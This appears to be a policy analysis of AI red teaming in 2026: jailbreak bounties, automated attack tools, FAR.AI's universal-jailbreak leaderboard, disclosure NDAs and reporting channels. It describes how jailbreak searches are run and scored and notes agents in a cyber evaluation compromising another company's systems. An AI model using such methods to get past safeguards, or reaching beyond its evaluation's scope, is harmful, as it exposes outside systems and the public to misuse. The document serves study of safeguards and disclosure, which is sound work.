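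Tests in which models take real actions can harm outside systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how agents taking a cyber evaluation compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Grading a written answer about a toxin doesn't carry this risk, though the grader may score the answer wrongly.

The focus on universal jailbreaks has largely carried over. OpenAI justified it for GPT-5.6 by arguing that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. For Astra, OpenAI still gives priority to reusable attacks but also tracks narrow ones that would enable an important step towards severe harm. This change is sensible for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software.

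### Whether automation replaces human testers

Software now does most of the repeating and varying of known attacks, such as rerunning old jailbreaks after a company changes a classifier. GPT-Red's results suggest that software is also taking over some of the search for new attacks, at least where it can check automatically whether an attack succeeded.

People still choose what to search for. OpenAI's staff built the scenarios in which GPT-Red learned to attack, and defined what it could control and what counted as success. Experts helped write the biological threat scenarios and validated the conversations that test the monitor. If the experts left out a route to a weapon, more computing power would not reveal the omission.

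It is less certain that automation will keep needing human attacks as starting points. The DALL-E 3 tests needed them because the machine-written prompts were variations on prompts people had written, but GPT-Red learned mainly by playing against other models. Future automated attackers may need people to define a harmful result but not to show them how to produce it.

The distinction between human and automated testing is also becoming less useful. The four private organisations that tested for OpenAI used both, as did the experts who found universal jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 that bounty contestants had missed. A skilled tester with good software may be more productive than either alone. If so, automation would make the few best testers more valuable and leave less for the average contestant to find. Open contests would then be less useful, though outside testing would still have a role.

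OpenAI says it will keep using human and third-party red teaming alongside GPT-Red. Its experience with GPT-5.6 supports that decision, though the decision could also be ordinary caution from a company announcing a new tool. The argument for dropping human testers would be much stronger if automated search examined a model first and UK AISI then found nothing in several months of testing with the same access as before.

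### What lasts and what wears out

A jailbreak loses most of its value to attackers once the company blocks it, but the company can still use it as a regression test. Passing that test is a modest achievement, because the company already knew the attack and could prepare for it.

Classifiers that read a model's internal activity do not carry over directly to another model, because the patterns of activity differ. OpenAI has to train and tune them separately for each model. It can reuse the design and presumably much of the training data, so the second version should take less work than the first. But the new classifier has to be tested again, because the earlier results do not apply to it.

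Automated tests stay useful for longer, but they also become less informative over time. On one of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, GPT-5.1 scored 64.9 percent and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100 percent. OpenAI dropped that test for Astra because it could no longer distinguish between recent models. A question set can also fail if its contents leak or are used in training, since a model may then refuse those questions without having become safer in general. Anthropic replaced half its bounty questions between rounds, which gives some protection against this but makes the rounds harder to compare.

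Descriptions of the threat seem to stay useful longest. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI still relied largely on the account of biological misuse it had written for GPT-5 almost a year earlier, including a framework of the steps an attacker must complete. Such a framework does not depend on how any particular model works, but it needs revision when models can help with something new.

Methods of rating severity could also be useful outside the company that developed them. OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common system for rating jailbreaks. If the companies agree on one, they could compare how serious their findings are without exchanging the attacks or revealing their test questions.

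The testers' own knowledge partly carries over, since a repair may block a prompt without blocking the idea behind it. OpenAI says its returning red teamers build up attack techniques over time. Some of that skill must go out of date as the safeguards change, but a tester who knows how a company's defences fit together and where they have failed before has a better place to start than one who has only a list of old prompts.

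## Whether companies have kept the habits

A company with a settled habit of outside testing would keep its program running after a launch, fix what testers find and check the fixes, publish the outcomes, and deal properly with reports from people it never invited. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their programs running after launches and have a fair record of fixing problems and checking the fixes. Anthropic publishes much more than OpenAI. Neither company has a good arrangement for an uninvited researcher who finds a biological jailbreak, and several of their largest competitors have none.

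### Programs that outlast a launch

Both companies now run their biology bounties without an end date, which addresses an old complaint about contests that lasted only a month or two. OpenAI's program still covers only biology. A company can easily announce a continuing program and then neglect it, and neither company seems to publish regular figures on the number of active testers or reports received.

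OpenAI has also kept paying for ordinary security work. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that in November 2026 the company raised its rewards for software flaws and planned a security "sprint" with outside researchers. But the security bounty has excluded jailbreaks since it opened, so we can learn little about the biology program from the higher rewards.

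Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programs, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both authors have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several of them.

A developer without a bounty may still commission outside tests. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* reports that AI companies often work with specialist biology evaluators such as SecureBio and Red Queen Bio.

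### Repairing and retesting

The clearest recent example of a repair came from a commissioned test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the nonprofit early access to the model on 26 October 2026. SecureBio tested whether the model would help someone evade screening, presumably the checks that suppliers run on orders for genetic material. With the classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had done better under similar conditions.

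SecureBio reported this on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later. The new version refused every request on the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its findings on 2 December. Outsiders can therefore follow the problem from discovery to repair, which they have never been able to do for an OpenAI bounty.

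The repair may have mattered less than the dates suggest. Versions with full production safeguards had refused the requests throughout, so the flaw was in an inner layer of defence. A perfect score on the test that exposed the flaw is weak evidence of how the model handles other requests, because OpenAI knew what to fix.

Repairs are harder to track when no outside organisation publishes the results. OpenAI says it patched the universal attacks that UK AISI found in ChatGPT agent, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a record of how long each reported jailbreak went unfixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act.

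*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported that UK AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. This doesn't show that companies neglect repairs, because a company could fix each flaw promptly and testers could still find new ones in its next model.

### The dispute over confidentiality

OpenAI has said nothing about its bounty results, and its testers can't provide that information either. Anthropic's testers can add little to what the company chooses to release.

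Anthropic lets participants disclose that the program exists and that they take part in it. They need the company's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has resolved, or to reveal the test questions, details of the safeguards, information about the models or the names of other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit indefinitely, with no further obligation to them.

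OpenAI's NDA for the GPT-5.5 bounty covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. Read literally, it would stop a tester from saying that months of work had produced nothing. NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* reports that participants in the permanent program must also sign an NDA before getting access.

The companies' main reason for secrecy is that someone could use a published jailbreak to get dangerous help before the company fixes it. That reason is sound. The danger can also continue after the fix, because a repair may block only close variants of an attack, and the same technique may still work on a competitor's model. This remaining danger is the best defence of Anthropic's rule about resolved jailbreaks.

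Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is dangerous but argue that the NDAs restrict much more than the danger requires and mostly protect the companies' reputations. Policymakers can't see how often safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them, and other researchers can't build on the findings. It is also unclear whether a tester who reports a technique to one company may warn a second company whose models it also works on. This last problem is the most serious, because secrecy could leave a known weakness unfixed.

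NDAs may also put off good testers. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign one to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, particularly when they might not be paid. Users of the technology forum Hacker News mostly criticised the terms of the GPT-5.5 bounty, and one whose interests matched the work wrote that an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many capable people stayed away, but if many did, an unclaimed prize would be weaker evidence that the safeguards are strong.

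Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep harmful answers and full prompts secret but let testers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set waiting period has passed. Testers could always inform governments and other affected developers. This seems a reasonable compromise. If a tester revealed that she had broken a model in 30 hours and that the company took nine days to respond, an attacker would learn that the model had been broken but not how. Everyone else would learn how long the safeguards held and how quickly the company responded.

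### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

FAR.AI showed that outsiders can publish this kind of information without releasing working attacks. On 29 July 2026 it launched a public ranking of how well the leading models resist universal jailbreaks. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, omits operational details. FAR.AI gave AI companies an unredacted version before publication and offers it to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers on request.

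FAR.AI's staff assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, most adapted from public sources. They generated 1,000 attacks by combining techniques at random, and one experienced red teamer put together another 500 by hand. They tried these attacks on models from four companies, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats.

Running every attack on all 360 requests would have cost too much, so FAR.AI screened them in stages. An attack first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI ran the attacks that passed both stages on the domain's full set of 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75 percent as universal. The first stage should reject few good attacks, since one that works on three quarters of requests would pass it about 97 percent of the time if its successes are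 independent.

The headline cost is the average amount an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend on random search to find one universal jailbreak. The cost is lower when random attacks succeed more often, and FAR.AI corrects for redundant attacks. If no attack succeeds, FAR.AI can calculate only a lower limit on the cost.

| Model | Developer | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks from 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
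|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Against Grok 4.5, 77 percent of the red teamer's attacks were universal, compared with about 6 percent of the random ones. The red teamer had not tailored the attacks to any one model. Experience therefore made a large difference against the weaker safeguards, even though the techniques were widely available.

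Grok was weakest in cybersecurity, where *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $24. It also claims that a $58 attack got harmful information from Grok in every domain, but the technical report counts an attack as universal if it works in just one. The expert attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many or more. SpaceXAI may have strengthened only its biological safeguards.

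The biology result is less certain than it looks, because FAR.AI's automatic graders missed about a third of the successful biology answers in a sample that its staff checked by hand. If the graders missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67 percent and would not count as universal. The miss rate can't have been that high for every attack, since the graders found ten universal attacks on Grok 4.3. In cybersecurity they missed only 11 percent of successful answers, so a count of zero is better evidence there. The false alarm rate was 2.3 percent overall, so the high counts for Grok and Gemini are unlikely to be grading errors.

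The zero results for Claude and GPT-5.6 also don't rule out many undiscovered jailbreaks. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of FAR.AI's techniques all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. There are more than 100 million possible combinations, so that rate would mean about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. UK AISI, which had better access and tailored its attacks to the system, did find universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

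FAR.AI used only fixed attacks, not methods that adjust to a model's responses, which can work better against strong defences but cost more. Another tracker, from the security company Gray Swan, found in December 2026 that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. FAR.AI also didn't check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. For its dollar figures, it assumed that the attacker already has its software, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a terrorist group would have to spend.

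FAR.AI had previously tested safeguards for both OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models withstood the attacks. The companies may have learned to block the kinds of attack FAR.AI's staff prefer. That would still be an improvement, but the results would overstate their lead against other attackers.

Along with the ranking, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards. No known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI recommends meeting the standard with several layers of defence, such as filters on inputs and outputs and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activity. A model that passes could still be insecure, but failing would show that its developer hasn't matched defences competitors already use, which is useful for a government to know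 before buying the product.

The models that withstood the test came from the two companies that pay for universal biological jailbreaks. We would expect this if outside testing works. But both companies had also spent more than a year building layered defences with help from government institutes and specialist firms, so the comparison can't isolate what the bounties contributed.

### Reports from uninvited researchers

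Anthropic's program for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 doesn't pay for findings, but it is the most open channel that a leading developer offers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a finding without an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies.

The two authors think Anthropic treats cyber and biological jailbreaks differently because of outside pressure, since it opened the cyber channel after the US government had forced it to suspend Fable 5. That probably explains the timing, but the difference also has a practical reason. Security researchers are used to publishing, and Anthropic argues that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. That argument would be hard to make for a method of getting help with a pathogen. This justifies stricter rules on publication in biology, but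 not a rule that may stop a tester from privately warning another developer.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak. This slightly overstates the problem at Anthropic, which accepts reports by email and has a form for biological jailbreaks that are already circulating. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty refers people to the company's private programs.

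Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they found a feedback button that gave no confirmation and no way to describe the method behind a harmful answer. A separate legal form carried a warning that submitting it would not guarantee any action. Google argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience partly supports each side, since its fixes work best against closely related attacks. Either way, Google would need to know the method, which its feedback button doesn't collect.

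In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak of one of SpaceXAI's models to the company's safety address. He included redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step guidance on a highly destructive chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The lack of any other reply may have been an oversight, but the company evidently still needed such reports nine months later, when FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5.

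Fear of lawsuits may explain some of the companies' silence. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a known risk could later help someone prove negligence. But OpenAI and Anthropic face the same danger and still pay people to create such records.

### Mindgard's report to Moonshot AI

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI received an unsolicited report that Mindgard, a British company that tests the security of AI systems, had jailbroken two Moonshot models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. According to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*, the jailbroken models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and could offer recommendations and further ideas. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the information would work, so the danger is hard to judge.

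Mindgard emailed Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, Aliyeva reports in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations*. Moonshot later told the BBC that it was looking into the findings internally and talking to Mindgard, and that it welcomed third-party testing as an important part of making AI safer.

That reply is better than an automated one, but it contains no date for a fix. The BBC's attention may also have prompted it, and most people who find a jailbreak can't count on attention from a major broadcaster. Mindgard sells security testing, so it had its own reason to seek publicity.

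Flaws are also harder for Moonshot to fix than for OpenAI or Anthropic because Kimi is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Moonshot can add safeguards to its own service but can't force people to update the copies they already have, so many users can get a fix only with the next model. The usual practice of keeping a flaw secret until the company has fixed it therefore offers less protection.

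A later Kimi model still had serious weaknesses. In November 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reported that the model complied with 0.3 percent of harmful requests when FAR.AI asked directly, and with up to 99.4 percent when FAR.AI used a simple attack. Mindgard may have used a different technique, so this doesn't show that Moonshot ignored Mindgard's report. But the model would have looked almost perfect in a test made up only of direct requests, which is why a company needs people who try to defeat the safeguards.

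### Safe harbor and shared reporting

No leading developer appears to have adopted the full safe harbor that academic researchers proposed in 2024, although OpenAI extended its protections to some safety research that year. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers might still not feel safe reporting jailbreaks because existing protections may not clearly cover them. Anthropic's cyber channel gives researchers permission to submit and publish findings. This permission helps, but it does not in itself protect their accounts from enforcement action.

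Shared reporting has made more progress. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, which has helped software companies coordinate repairs and publication since 1988. FLARE-AI gives researchers somewhere to send a jailbreak that affects several models, but it works only if AI companies choose to cooperate.

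Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have also agreed to share information about weaknesses and threats privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement, which would show whether a jailbreak reported to one company usually reaches the others.

The forum has also drafted a common scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on much the same four factors as Anthropic's draft scale, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the draft before then.

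Both scales measure added ability against what attackers can already get elsewhere. That is sensible, but it means weak safeguards at one company can make another company's failures look less serious. If a competitor's poorly protected model will already do a task, a jailbreak that gets Claude to do the same task adds little and may receive a low score.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's larger proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them by one standard and notify every affected company and the relevant governments at once. Participating companies would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how often each model failed and how long repairs took. This would solve most of the problems with the current channels. But the clearinghouse would also hold working jailbreaks for many companies' models, making it a tempting target for thieves, so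 it would need excellent security.

### What obliges companies to continue

The companies' safety policies are the most obvious place to look for an obligation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A policy that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

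The grades measure what the companies promised in their policies at the time, which can differ from what they do. Most policies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended red teaming. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and some commitments became weaker in later versions without a clear explanation. Seven of the 12 policies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

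Policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework create a more indirect obligation. Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the company needs evidence that its safeguards work before releasing the model, but that evidence doesn't have to come from a bounty.

Two laws give the policies some legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to submit a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

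In their account, neither law requires a company to run a jailbreak bounty. California's law could require a company to keep a bounty it had clearly promised in its framework. But a company that promises regular outside testing takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer promises avoids, so the fines may discourage the specific commitments that would make these programs harder to abandon.
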